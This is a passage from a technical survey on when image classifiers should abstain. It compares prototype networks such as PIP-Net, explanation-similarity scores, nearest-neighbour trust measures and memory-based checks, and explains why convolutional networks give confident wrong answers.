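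Of the handwritten digits in the test set, 70% scored above 0.85, compared with 19% of pictures of clothing and 26% of letters in unusual fonts. A threshold of 0.85 would therefore reject 30% of ordinary digits and still accept about a fifth of the clothing pictures and a quarter of the letters. Both error rates are high for such an easy dataset. The scores also fell along with accuracy as the researchers rotated the digits by up to 50 degrees, and they were low for most of the ImageNet pictures that the researchers had altered with stickers or small changes to the pixels.

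These rotated and attacked images belong to known classes. But the attacks cause errors that depend on a few planted pixels, so a test that removes a few pixels is well suited to catching them. An ordinary confusion between two breeds may depend on the whole coat and pass the test. A correctly recognised husky in the distance may depend on only a handful of pixels and fail it.

*Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Hornauer and Belagiannis (2022), uses heatmaps that indicate how an input seems to differ from a familiar image. They are not attributions, which would show what contributed to the logit. For each image in a training set of outliers, the researchers found the known image of the predicted class with the most similar penultimate-layer features and subtracted one image from the other. They then trained a second network to produce this difference from the classifier's features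 and predicted class, and to produce an empty map for known images. The score is the average brightness of the map.

With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this score averaged an AUROC of 96.5, compared with 90.7 for softmax confidence. On Tiny ImageNet it scored 85.3, about the same as ReAct at 85.5. The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because the second network was trained on 10,000 to 20,000 example outliers and most of the other methods used none.

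### Typical explanations of wrong answers

Nearly all of these results concern images from outside the known classes, and none shows how well explanation similarity ranks a network's ordinary mistakes below its correct answers. Applying the criterion to ordinary mistakes assumes that wrong predictions have unusual explanations and that correct ones have typical explanations, and either assumption can be false.

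Dreyer and colleagues found a wrong prediction whose explanation was typical of the predicted class. A VGG-16 labelled a blurry picture from a collection of scenes as a "Windsor tie", and PCX accepted the prediction as normal. The most relevant concept was blur. Many training pictures of ties had a low resolution, so the network had learned to treat blur as evidence for a tie, and the prototype for the class included it. A person who looks at the concepts in the comparison can notice the flaw, but a rule based on the similarity score alone would let the classifier answer.

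Mistakes between similar classes are likely to be a larger problem. If the dog-breed classifier mistakes a retriever for a Labrador because of its pale coat and drooping ears, the explanation will contain those features, as it does for real Labradors. In Dreyer and colleagues' VGG-16, the prototypes for two small birds, the brambling and the robin, had a cosine similarity of 0.80, so a brambling mistaken for a robin could have a fairly typical robin explanation. Softmax confidence is more likely to catch such an error if the two classes are nearly tied.

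An explanation also omits any feature with zero weight for the predicted class, because that feature adds nothing to the logit. Suppose the husky weights are (3, 2, 0.5, 0), huskies usually have features (1, 1, 1, 0), and a strange object has features (1, 1, 1, 5). The fourth feature is strong evidence of something else, and the cosine between the two feature vectors is only 0.33. But the contributions are (3, 2, 0.5, 0) in both cases, so the explanations have a cosine of 1. The filtering that helped relevances separate kinds of cats can therefore hide the one feature that distinguishes a new object from the predicted class. Comparing explanations at an earlier layer, or checking the runner-up class as well, would hide less.

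The second half of the assumption fails for correct predictions on rare kinds of image. Dreyer and colleagues found a cluster of ImageNet training images labelled "carton" that show cats sitting in cartons. The network used cat features to recognise them, so their explanations were outliers for the class even though the label was right. When the researchers allowed more prototypes per class, these images had their own prototype and were no longer outliers.

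More prototypes do not always improve the score, because some can represent errors in the data and make explanations that reflect those errors look typical of the class. Some of the prototypes that Dreyer and colleagues found represented tigers labelled "tiger cat" and buses labelled "passenger car". The most characteristic concept of the main carton prototype was a grey watermark that covered many of the training pictures. The explanation for a carton without the watermark would be less similar to that prototype, even though the network then has to rely on the carton itself. An engineer should therefore inspect the prototypes before using them as a standard. This takes far less work than inspecting every prediction, though it is still a lot of work with 1,000 classes.

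### How reliable the explanations are

Faults in the attribution method also affect the similarity score. Some methods depend too little on the network. An edge detector can outline a husky without any network, and a heatmap that mostly traces edges would look equally convincing whether the prediction was right or wrong. One check is to replace the trained weights with random numbers and make the map again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot reflect what the network learned. Another check is to delete the features the map ranks highest and see whether the class score falls.

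Dreyer and colleagues used the deletion test to choose among attribution methods, and also measured how much the prototypes changed when they left out part of the data. Stability alone proved a poor guide. Prototypes based on each channel's maximum activation were among the most stable, with over 99% similarity between different parts of the data, but they separated related classes barely better than chance (54% to 58% AUROC). Prototypes from relevance propagation were somewhat less stable, at 91% to 96%, but far more useful. An activation does not depend on which class the network predicted, so it can be perfectly repeatable and still contain little information about the decision.

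Attributions can also have the opposite fault, which is instability. Jha and colleagues cite work by Ghorbani and colleagues showing that attributions can be sensitive to small changes in the input, and acknowledge that an attacker might exploit this to mislead a confidence score. They expect fooling both the network and the score to be harder than fooling the network alone, but they did not test an attack on both.

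Ordinary noise can also alter an explanation, especially where the model is uncertain. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, sorted test cases from three tabular datasets by how much the trees disagreed in a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. They explained each prediction with SHAP, which estimates how much each input feature moved the prediction away from the average, then added noise to the input and explained the prediction again. They measured stability by Kendall's τ, the share of feature pairs that keep their order of importance minus the share that swap. In all three datasets, explanations were much less stable for the third of cases with the most disagreement than for the other two thirds.

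They then pooled cases with ten levels of noise and called an explanation stable if τ was at least 0.7. Among the half of the cases with the least disagreement, 99.6% of explanations were stable on a dataset of dried beans and 100% on one of rice grains, compared with about 81% and 88% over all cases, as their figures imply. On wine quality, where the labels are subjective, the share rose only from about 64% to 73.5%. With a small neural network and another explanation method, LIME, the average τ on the wine data fell slightly when they discarded the uncertain half, from 0.747 to 0.725.

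Their evidence on images is weaker. They trained a small convolutional network to recognise two diseases and healthy tissue in photographs of tomato leaves, then added noise at seven levels to 100 test images. As the noise increased, average uncertainty rose and the heatmaps became less like the originals, giving a rank correlation of −1 between uncertainty and similarity. However, this correlation is between averages at the seven levels, and noise could drive both even if uncertainty doesn't predict which *individual* heatmaps are fragile. Mikriukov and colleagues also report that removing the top SHAP features shifted the low-uncertainty predictions more, and interpret this as a sign that their explanations were more faithful. A simpler reading is that confident predictions have larger contributions to remove.

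If uncertain predictions tend to have unstable explanations, a low similarity score may often flag the same predictions as the softmax, which takes much less computation. The explanation can add most when the network is confident and its explanation is stable but unusual for the predicted class, as when the network recognises a husky by the snow.

### Unusual explanations and bad explanations

A classifier might also abstain because its explanation is poor, even if its prediction is correct. A doctor who has to justify a decision may have no use for a correct label with a nonsensical reason. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for this called REX, which trains a small second classifier on explanations that people have rated as good or bad. This second classifier takes as input the relevance of each feature and computed measures of whether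 the explanation matches the model's behaviour and whether it is stable.

One of the rules the researchers compared with REX rejects any explanation far from those seen in training. This is close to this section's criterion, except that it pools the explanations of all classes. To get real ratings, they recruited 175 people who knew football and showed them a model's estimate of the chance that a shot would score, along with an explanation. Five people rated each of 1,050 explanations. After removing unreliable raters and explanations on which the raters disagreed, the researchers measured how well each rule ranked good explanations above bad ones.

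| Rule | AUROC |
|---|---|
| REX | 0.64 |
| Rating predictor trained only on explanations | 0.53 |
| Explanation unlike those in training | 0.49 |
| Low confidence | 0.46 |
| Input unlike those in training | 0.39 |

People were thus no more likely to judge an unusual explanation bad than any other. REX did better, but its AUROC of 0.64 is still weak. On five other tabular datasets with simulated ratings, its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.99, but those ratings came partly from the same two computed measures that REX receives as inputs, so the football result is the fairer test.

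On one of the simulated datasets, where the task was to tell sleep from waking in brain recordings, confidence had an AUROC of 0.24. This is far below chance, and it means the predictions with the worst explanations tended to be the confident ones. Reversing the ranking would have given 0.76, almost as good as REX at 0.77. Keeping only the confident predictions on that dataset would have left worse explanations on average.

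The football ratings measure whether people agreed with an explanation, not whether the prediction was correct, so they cannot show how well unusual explanations flag errors. REX has the same limit because it learns nothing about errors during training. Stradiotti and colleagues therefore suggest using REX alongside a conventional abstention rule, so that the system abstains if either the prediction or its explanation seems unreliable.

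## Comparing an input with prototypes and known examples

Unlike PCX, a part-prototype network uses prototypes to make its predictions. It matches regions of the image to parts it learned in training, such as a beak or a wheel, and adds up the matches for each class, so the matches both produce the prediction and explain it. Most of these networks descend from ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2019). One can also keep an ordinary classifier and compare each new input directly with labelled examples.

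### PIP-Net's scoring sheet

Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, designed a part-prototype network that can abstain. It processes an image as follows:

1. A convolutional network divides the image into a grid of patches, 26 by 26 in one version, and computes a value for each patch and each of *D* possible prototypes (768 in that version).
2. A softmax over the prototypes turns each patch's values into probabilities $z_{u,d}$ that patch *u* shows prototype *d*.
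3. The highest probability over all patches becomes the prototype's presence, $p_d = \max_u z_{u,d}$.
4. Each class adds up the presences, multiplied by weights that cannot be negative:
$$s_k = \sum_d w_{kd}\, p_d, \qquad w_{kd} \ge 0$$

The network predicts the class with the highest score and abstains if that score is too low. It does not apply softmax to the class scores at test time, so an image without relevant parts scores close to zero for every class. The table shows a small scoring sheet for two breeds.

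| Part | Husky weight | Labrador weight | Presence in a husky photo | Presence in a teapot photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed ears | 4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| Masked face | 6 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Drooping ears | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Short pale coat | 0 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

The husky photo scores 0.9 × 4 + 1.0 × 6 = 9.6 for husky and 0.5 for Labrador. The teapot scores 0.08 for husky and 0.18 for Labrador. With a threshold of 5, the classifier answers "husky" for the husky photo and abstains on the teapot.

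A photograph of a husky beside a Labrador might score 8 for both classes. A softmax would turn these scores into probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the teapot's into 0.475 and 0.525. These probabilities are nearly the same, but the unnormalised scores distinguish the picture of two dogs from the picture of the teapot.

This is the largest-logit criterion in a network where nothing can subtract from a logit. A small logit in PIP-Net therefore means that the relevant parts are weak or missing, whereas in an ordinary network it may mean that strong positive and negative contributions cancelled. An unfamiliar input can still score highly if its parts resemble those of a known class. For example, a cat with pointed ears could score 3.6 for husky, and a classifier with a threshold of 3 would accept it.

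Each patch's probabilities across the prototypes sum to one, even when the patch shows something unfamiliar, such as part of a teapot. For the network to abstain, that probability has to spread thinly or go to prototypes that have no weight for any class. In the version trained on 37 breeds of cats and dogs, only about 172 of the 768 possible prototypes had a non-zero weight, which leaves many others for such patches to match. But the design does not guarantee that a teapot's spout will match one of those rather than the prototype for "pointed ears".

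In 2023, Nauta and colleagues tested abstention by training a network on one dataset and showing it images from two others. They set a threshold for each class so that the network accepted 95% of familiar images. The table shows how many unfamiliar images it accepted.

| Trained on | Pets | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | – | 12.9% | 0.9% |
| Birds | 8.1% | – | 1.1% |
| Cars | 5.6% | 7.8% | – |

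These rates are low, but cars and birds share hardly any parts. The experiment did not include a bird species missing from the training data or a Labrador that the network mistakes for a retriever, both of which would be harder cases.

The design can also reduce accuracy. On 158 ImageNet classes, PIP-Net classified 85% of images correctly and an ordinary ConvNeXt 91%, although Nauta and colleagues had not tuned PIP-Net for that dataset. To match a ConvNeXt that never abstains, PIP-Net would have to abstain on enough of its errors to lower its error rate from 15% to 9% on the images it does classify.

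### Prototypes that do not match what people see

Nauta and colleagues illustrate a weakness of earlier part-prototype networks with clip-art pictures of two children. A picture is labelled "happy" if it contains the sun or a dog, and "sad" otherwise. A person would expect one prototype for the sun and another for the dog. Earlier networks are trained to find the same prototypes in images of the same class, so they may learn a single prototype that responds to both. A reviewer shown a patch of sun as the example of that prototype would misunderstand why the network accepted a picture of a dog.

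PIP-Net is designed to prevent this by learning prototypes before it trains on class labels. In this first stage, the network receives two altered versions of the same picture and is rewarded for assigning corresponding patches to the same prototype. It is also rewarded for using every prototype at least once in each batch of images, which prevents the trivial solution of assigning every patch to one prototype.

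For the ten bird images that best matched each prototype, the researchers checked how often the matching patches contained the same body part. This measure, called purity, averaged 0.93 on test images for PIP-Net with a ConvNeXt, 0.65 with a ResNet-50, and 0.46 for ProtoPNet. Prototypes that people would find meaningful but that are not body parts, such as "anything bright blue", score low, so purity probably understates how understandable some prototypes are.

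A prototype with high purity can still be a bad reason for an answer. In *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024) describe a bird network that used the absence of water in the background as evidence for a cardinal. This rule is understandable and usually right, but it would count against a cardinal at a pond. They call deep prototype networks partially interpretable at best, because people can follow the final addition but not the layers that determine which patches count as similar.

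Adding up the weighted matches can also mislead, because a weak match with a large weight can add more to a score than a stronger match. Saralajew and colleagues found that PIP-Net's weights averaged 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay. At those averages, a part with a presence of 0.62 adds as much to the blue jay's score as a perfect match adds to the green jay's. In one of their examples, PIP-Net labelled a fish crow as a raven because the weaker match to a hooked beak had a larger weight than the stronger match to crow feathers. Setting a separate threshold for each class corrects for uneven weights in the decision to abstain, but not in the choice of class.

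### Evidence from absent parts

Saralajew and colleagues replaced PIP-Net's last layer with one that balances the weights and also draws evidence from absence. The score for class *c* is

$$p_c(x) = \sum_k b_{ck}\,\big[\,r_{ck}\, d_k + (1 - r_{ck})(1 - d_k)\,\big],$$

where $d_k$ is how strongly the network detects part *k*, $r_{ck}$ is the probability that the class requires the part, and $b_{ck}$ is the part's share of the decision. The shares of each class sum to one, so every score lies between 0 and 1.

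Suppose "husky" requires pointed ears (share 0.4) and a masked face (0.4), and requires slit pupils to be absent (0.2).

| Image | Pointed ears | Masked face | Slit pupils | Husky score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Cat | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.42 |
| Teapot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The cat loses most of the 0.2 it would have received without slit pupils, but the teapot receives the full 0.2 because it has no slit pupils. A class that relies mainly on absences would give a high score to a blank wall, so the threshold has to be higher than the score an input can get from absences alone, which differs from class to class.

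With the same ConvNeXt, the new layer raised accuracy from 84.3% to 87.8% on birds, from 88.2% to 93.0% on cars and from 92.0% to 93.9% on pets. A version restricted to evidence from present parts reached only 28.6% on birds, and Saralajew and colleagues conclude that evidence from absent parts accounts for the gain. Lacking that evidence cannot fully explain the 28.6%, because PIP-Net also uses only present parts and does not score so low. The requirement that the weights sum to one, or the training procedure, must also contribute.

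They also prove how far an attacker must move an input to change its class. In the simplest version, each prototype is a whole image, and similarity falls exponentially with distance, $d_k = e^{-\text{dist}_k/\sigma}$. Moving the input by a distance ε changes its distance to any prototype by at most ε, so each similarity changes by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon/\sigma}$. If only present parts count, the predicted class's score can shrink by that factor while the runner-up's grows by it. The prediction is therefore safe as long as

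$$\varepsilon < \frac{\sigma}{2} \ln \frac{p_{\text{predicted}}}{p_{\text{runner-up}}}.$$

With scores of 0.8 and 0.2 and σ = 1, the input can move by 0.69 without changing the prediction. This bound could serve as a confidence score, though the experiments measured accuracy and robustness, not abstention. On handwritten digits, a network of this kind classified 83.6% of images correctly, and 60.7% when an attacker could move each image by a distance of 1. The bound guaranteed correct predictions under such attacks for only 34.9% of images, so it would also flag many predictions that the attack failed to change. In a deep network, the guarantee covers changes to the features, and a barely visible change to the pixels may change the features a lot.

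Exponential similarities also help with unfamiliar inputs. When an input is far from every prototype, all its similarities are close to zero, so no class stands out. This works only if the layers before the comparison map unfamiliar images far from the prototypes.

### The same explanation for different predictions

A prototype explanation can be accurate without explaining why the classifier gave its answer. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an invented penguin classifier in the style of ProtoPNet, where similarities can exceed 1.

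| Prototype | Emperor weight | Royal weight | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Emperor score** | | | 47 | 137 |
| **Royal score** | | | 115 | 115 |

ProtoPNet explains a prediction by listing the strongest matches. If it lists only one, the explanation is "royal beak, 8" for both images, even though it predicts a royal penguin for image 1 and an emperor for image 2. Listing all the evidence for "royal penguin" would not distinguish the images either, because that evidence is the same in both. They differ only in the evidence for "emperor penguin", which is another reason for explanation similarity to include the runner-up class.

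Soria and colleagues therefore require an explanation to guarantee the prediction, meaning that every input that fits the explanation must get the same class. To test this, one sets every similarity that the explanation leaves open to the value most favourable to a rival class and checks whether the predicted class still wins. "Royal beak, 8" as the strongest match implies only that no other similarity is above 8, and in the worst case the emperor wins by 216 to 120. Adding "neck patch, 3" as the next strongest match limits the remaining similarities to at most 3. The worst case is then 95 for the royal penguin and 81 for the emperor, so these two matches are enough to guarantee the prediction for image 1.

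Real networks need far more matches. The researchers trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets and added matches in order of strength until the prediction was guaranteed. Handwritten digits were the only dataset for which ten matches were enough on average. The table gives the average number for three of the other datasets.

| Dataset | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 12 | 141 |
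| Pets | 68 | 123 |
| Birds | 217 | 352 |

A list of 217 matches for one bird is too long for a person to review. The difference between the columns is more useful, and Soria and colleagues suggest that the size of a sufficient explanation could indicate the model's uncertainty. However, they report averages, which do not show how well size ranks individual errors. Size may also give largely the same information as the logit margin, because a class with a large lead needs fewer matches to secure it, and the margin can be computed with a single subtraction.

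### Distances to labelled examples

Any classifier can get a second opinion from its training set. The Trust Score, which Jiang, Kim and colleagues proposed in *To Trust or Not to Trust a Classifier* (2018), compares two distances:

$$T(x) = \frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest example of any other class}}{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest example of the predicted class}}$$

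We can measure the distance between pixels or, more usefully for photographs, between features from the network's penultimate layer. Suppose the network labels an image "husky" when the nearest husky is at distance 4, the nearest Labrador at 2 and the nearest dachshund at 5. The Trust Score is 2/4 = 0.5. The image is closer to a Labrador than to any husky, so the label is doubtful. If the nearest husky were at distance 1 and the nearest other dog at 3, the score would be 3.

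A single mislabelled example can distort the ratio. If a husky photograph mislabelled "Labrador" lay at distance 0.5 from the input, the score would drop from 3 to 0.5. The method therefore first discards a fixed share of each class's examples, those whose *k*-th nearest example of the same class is farthest away. A mislabelled husky usually lies far from the Labradors, so it would be among those removed.

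Taking a ratio discards the overall distance. A teapot at distance 40 from the nearest husky and 120 from every other breed also has a Trust Score of 3. The score is therefore useful when it is unclear which known class is right, but detecting novel inputs also requires a limit on the distance itself. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) scales the feature vectors to length 1 and rejects an image if its *k*-th nearest training example is too far away.

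*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) looks at labels and at several layers of the network. At each layer it finds the *k* training images with the most similar activations. For every class it then counts the neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label:

$$\alpha(x, c) = \sum_{\text{layers } l} \#\{\text{neighbours of } x \text{ at layer } l \text{ whose label is not } c\}$$

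With three layers and five neighbours at each, an image might have 4, 2 and 0 neighbours that are not huskies, so α is 6 out of a possible 15. The method judges whether 6 is high by computing the same count for held-out images and their true labels. The credibility of "husky" is 0.30 if 30 of 100 held-out images have a count of 6 or more, and 0.01 if only one does. The method predicts the class with the highest credibility and can abstain when that credibility is low.

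An image that resembles a husky only in the last layer will have neighbours from several classes in the earlier layers. A score computed from the last layer alone would not reflect this. But every image has *k* nearest neighbours, however distant, so a teapot whose neighbours all happen to be huskies gets full credibility.

Class-wise activation monitors replace the full training set with a smaller record for each class. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2023) built SENA, which compares the activations of a new input with representative activations recorded in training. The record includes both images of the class that the network recognised and images that it missed. SENA's target is the unreliable prediction, whether or not the input is an outlier. A simple rule in the same spirit, for a predicted class *k*, would be

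$$g(x) = \max_{a \in R_k} \cos(h, a) - \max_{a \in E_k} \cos(h, a),$$

where $R_k$ holds the features of images that the network correctly labelled *k* and $E_k$ those of images that it wrongly labelled *k*. An image with a cosine of 0.90 to its closest correct case and 0.97 to its closest error gets −0.07, although it looks typical of the class. The record of errors is the difficult part to obtain. A network that classifies nearly all its training images correctly leaves few mistakes to store, and they may differ from the mistakes it will make later.

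### Prototypes and memories for multimodal models

Models that process both images and text can answer in words, so they may have no fixed list of classes and no softmax over them. Comparison with known cases still works because it needs only a similarity measure.

In *Prototype-Based Selective Prediction for Multimodal Instruction Models*, Soares, Vital Brazil and colleagues place prototypes among a model's internal representations without retraining the model. They base confidence on an input's distance to the prototypes, where a large distance suggests novelty, and on the margin between the two nearest prototypes, where a small margin suggests ambiguity. They report that this method consistently outperformed softmax confidence and other representation-based scores on CLINC150, a collection of short requests to a digital assistant, and on medical questions about images.

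Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Data to Say No*, use a memory of images with captions to check another model's answers. An encoder such as SigLIP turns images and texts into vectors that are close together when image and text match. The simplest check is the cosine between the image's vector and that of the predicted label. Sarkar and colleagues found that this cosine varies a lot between images of the same class, and more for some classes than for others. Their method works in three steps:

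1. Find the *K* captions in memory closest to the image (15 by default).
2. Average their vectors $t_i$, weighted by their similarity $\gamma_i$ to the image:
$$\tilde t = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_i\, t_i}{\sum_i \gamma_i}$$
3. Compare this average with the vector $v_y$ of the predicted label, relative to all the possible labels, where *T* is a constant:
$$g = \frac{e^{\cos(\tilde t,\, v_y)/T}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\tilde t,\, v_k)/T}}$$

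When the answer is a free-form caption, the program makes up alternatives by replacing the caption's nouns. For "a girl walking a dog", one alternative might be "a girl walking a cat".

The table gives the AURC for three classification tasks. The last column is UCF-101, a dataset of human actions.

| Memory | Flowers | Pets | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain cosine) | 0.074 | 0.169 | 0.113 |
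| Training images of the same task | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.078 |
| About 15 million general images | 0.063 | 0.114 | 0.088 |
| Flower images only | 0.062 | 0.228 | 0.232 |

A suitable memory more than halves the area for pets. But an unsuitable memory, such as one of flowers, makes the ranking of predictions about pets and actions much worse than using no memory. An engineer who reuses a memory from an earlier project could therefore make abstention less reliable without changing the classifier.

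Chest X-rays gave a similar result. On one X-ray collection, the plain cosine had an AURC of 0.264, and a memory of general images improved it only to 0.252. X-rays from a different collection lowered it to 0.134, so the memory needs the right kind of image, but not necessarily images from the same source.

The size of the gain is less certain. In a separate test of the method's components on flowers, comparing labels gave 0.121 without a memory and 0.063 with one, which would be a large effect. But the plain cosine gave 0.172 in that test and 0.074 in the main comparison, even though both used the same encoder.

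### What it costs to keep examples

PIP-Net stores its prototypes as filters inside the network and needs the training images only to illustrate them. Methods based on nearest examples must keep the examples, or at least their feature vectors, while the classifier is in use.

Sarkar and colleagues measured 2.27 kilobytes of storage and 10.4 milliseconds of computation per example for one of the smaller encoders. At that rate, 15 million examples need about 34 gigabytes and 43 hours of preparation on one graphics card, whereas 110,000 need a quarter of a gigabyte and 19 minutes. The preparation happens once. After that, the plain check took 14 milliseconds per image, and the memory added less than a millisecond.

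A smaller memory may work as well. Randomly cutting it to a fifth of its size left the three classification results unchanged, but the AURC for captions of everyday photographs worsened from 0.109 to 0.138. Captions can describe almost anything, so removing examples is more likely to discard the only relevant ones. Anyone using the Trust Score or a related method must also choose how many examples to keep, and random removal would lose rare cases first, such as an uncommon type of husky.

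## Why convolutional networks accept their own wrong predictions

A threshold cannot stop a wrong prediction whose score lies above it. The share of errors that get through in this way is

$$\text{accepted errors} = \frac{\text{wrong predictions with } g(x) \ge \tau}{\text{all wrong predictions}} = \frac{\text{coverage} \times \text{selective risk}}{\text{error rate at full coverage}}.$$

If the classifier rejected images at random, the share of its wrong predictions that it accepts would equal the coverage, so a useful score has to make that share much lower than the coverage. Selective risk alone can hide a poor score, because an accurate network has a low selective risk even if none of its errors are rejected.

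The table gives the share for Rabanser's single ResNet-18 networks, scored by softmax confidence, and for Alshamlan's brain-scan classifier. The last column shows what a perfect ranking would accept at the same coverage.

| Classifier | Coverage | Accepted errors | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 21% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80% | 58% | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 14% | 0% |
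| StanfordCars | 80% | 44% | 11% |
| Brain scans | 98% | 65% | 47% |

On CIFAR-100, rejecting a fifth of the images still leaves more than half of the errors. Many of these have middling confidence, and a stricter threshold removes them. Others have confidence as high as that of correct predictions. On CIFAR-10, one in ten errors remains even when the network classifies only half of the images.

### Confident errors on clothes and digits

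Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared two convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes. They measured calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts the *n* predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{average confidence}(B_m)\,\big|$$

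| | VGG16-based network | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable parameters | 90 million | 6 million |
| Best accuracy | 92.99% | 89.72% |
| ECE | 5.66% | 2.82% |
| ECE with Monte Carlo dropout | 5.61% | 1.37% |

VGG was more accurate than GoogLeNet but worse calibrated, which Ruijs and colleagues attribute to overconfidence. They do not report how many errors exceeded a confidence threshold, but their figures imply a lower limit on the errors' average confidence. If all of the miscalibration is overconfidence, VGG's average confidence is about 92.99 + 5.66 = 98.65%, or 1.35 points short of certainty. Wrong predictions make up 7.01% of the total, so even if they account for the whole shortfall, their average confidence is still about 1 − 1.35/7.01, or 0.81. The same calculation for GoogLeNet gives a limit of only 0.27.

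*Random-Set Neural Networks (RS-NN)* (2023) gives a more extreme example, in which an ordinary convolutional network labelled a rotated handwritten 8 as a 6, with a confidence of 99.95% and an entropy of 0.006 bits. Almost no threshold on the predicted probabilities would reject this error. A random-set network labelled the same image as an 8, with a confidence of 49.7% and an entropy of 2.16 bits, out of a maximum of 3.32 for ten classes.

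A random-set network can assign probability to a set of classes without dividing it among the members. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, describes how it works:

1. Before training, a program looks for classes whose features overlap and chooses a limited number of sets of such classes. For tasks with ten classes, Manchingal used 20 sets in addition to the single classes.
2. The network has a separate output between 0 and 1 for each set. The training target is 1 if the set contains the true class and 0 otherwise. The output is the network's "belief" in the set.
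3. Subtracting the beliefs that belong to smaller sets leaves each set's own mass. For example, the mass of {6, 8} is the belief in {6, 8} minus the beliefs in {6} and {8}.
4. Dividing each set's mass equally among its members gives ordinary class probabilities.

Suppose the masses are 0.3 for {8}, 0.1 for {6}, 0.4 for {6, 8} and 0.2 for {3, 8}. If each shared mass is split equally between its digits, the probability of an 8 is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6. It could be as low as 0.3 if none of the shared mass belongs to the 8, or as high as 0.9 if all of it does. The width of this range, here 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, is the mass shared between 8 and other digits. The width was 0.482 for the rotated 8.

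On CIFAR-10, Manchingal's random-set network had an accuracy of 93.5% and an ECE of 4.8%, compared with 92.1% and 6.7% for an ordinary network of the same design. The two were equally fast at test time. An ensemble of five networks also had an ECE of 4.8%. These gains are moderate. The rotated 8 is a single example that the researchers chose, so it can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur. With a threshold of 0.9, the ordinary network would return a wrong answer for it and the random-set network would withhold a right one, which is still the better outcome for an image this unclear.

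Confident errors are also easy to produce on purpose. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune started from random patterns and repeatedly kept the variants that a digit classifier labelled most confidently. After 200 rounds, the classifier's median confidence was 99.99%, although people could not recognise digits in the images.

### How the logit gaps become so large

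The softmax has to distribute all the probability among the known classes, so high confidence requires only that one logit be well ahead of the rest. If it leads each of the other *K* − 1 logits by a gap *d*, the confidence is

$$p_{(1)} = \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-d}}.$$

Softmax gives the top class a probability of 99.95% if its logit exceeds each of the others by 9.8 with ten classes, or by 14.5 with 1,000. The gap can be this large even when the image matches no class well, as long as it matches the other classes worse.

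Training encourages large gaps between class scores. In a two-class problem, the cross-entropy loss of a correctly classified image is ln(1 + *e*^(−*d*)), where *d* is the gap. The loss falls from 0.127 at a gap of 2 to 0.0067 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10, and never reaches zero. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, multiplying the final layer's weights and biases by any number above 1 lowers the loss on all of them. This leaves the predicted labels unchanged but makes every prediction more confident, including wrong predictions on new images. If the network mislabels a test image with a gap of 2, its confidence is 0.88, and doubling the final layer's weights and biases raises this to 0.98.

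Penalizing large weights and stopping training early both limit this growth. As expected, the VGG network of Ruijs and colleagues approached 100% training accuracy, and its training loss kept falling after the loss on held-out images had levelled off, whereas GoogLeNet's two losses fell together. The networks also differ in design and have very different numbers of parameters, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues had described the same separation between accuracy and loss in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017).

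With two classes, scaling all logits up by the same factor makes a fixed confidence threshold less strict but doesn't change how the images rank by confidence. Wrong training labels can change that ranking. The gradient of the loss with respect to a class's logit is the predicted probability minus the target. If a training image of a husky is labelled "Labrador" and the network gives "Labrador" a probability of 0.01, the gradient for that logit has a magnitude of 0.99, compared with perhaps 0.01 for a well-fitted image. A large network can therefore memorise the wrong label, and may then repeat it confidently on similar images.

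In *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) tested an extreme version by randomly relabelling every monkey in the training set of STL-10, a ten-class image dataset. The new labels contained no information about monkeys, so a classifier shown a new monkey should have given all ten classes roughly equal probabilities. Yet an ordinary VGG-16 classified some of the test monkeys with confidence above 0.9, and most of those predictions were for classes other than monkey.

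A further cause lies in the shape of the function that a ReLU network computes. ReLU is the operation that sets negative sums to zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that confidence in such networks generally approaches 1 far from the training data. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. As long as no unit switches on or off, every layer only multiplies, adds and averages, so each logit is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant.
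2. Take any image *x* and multiply all its pixels by a growing number α. There are finitely many patterns of active units, and beyond some value of α the pattern no longer changes.
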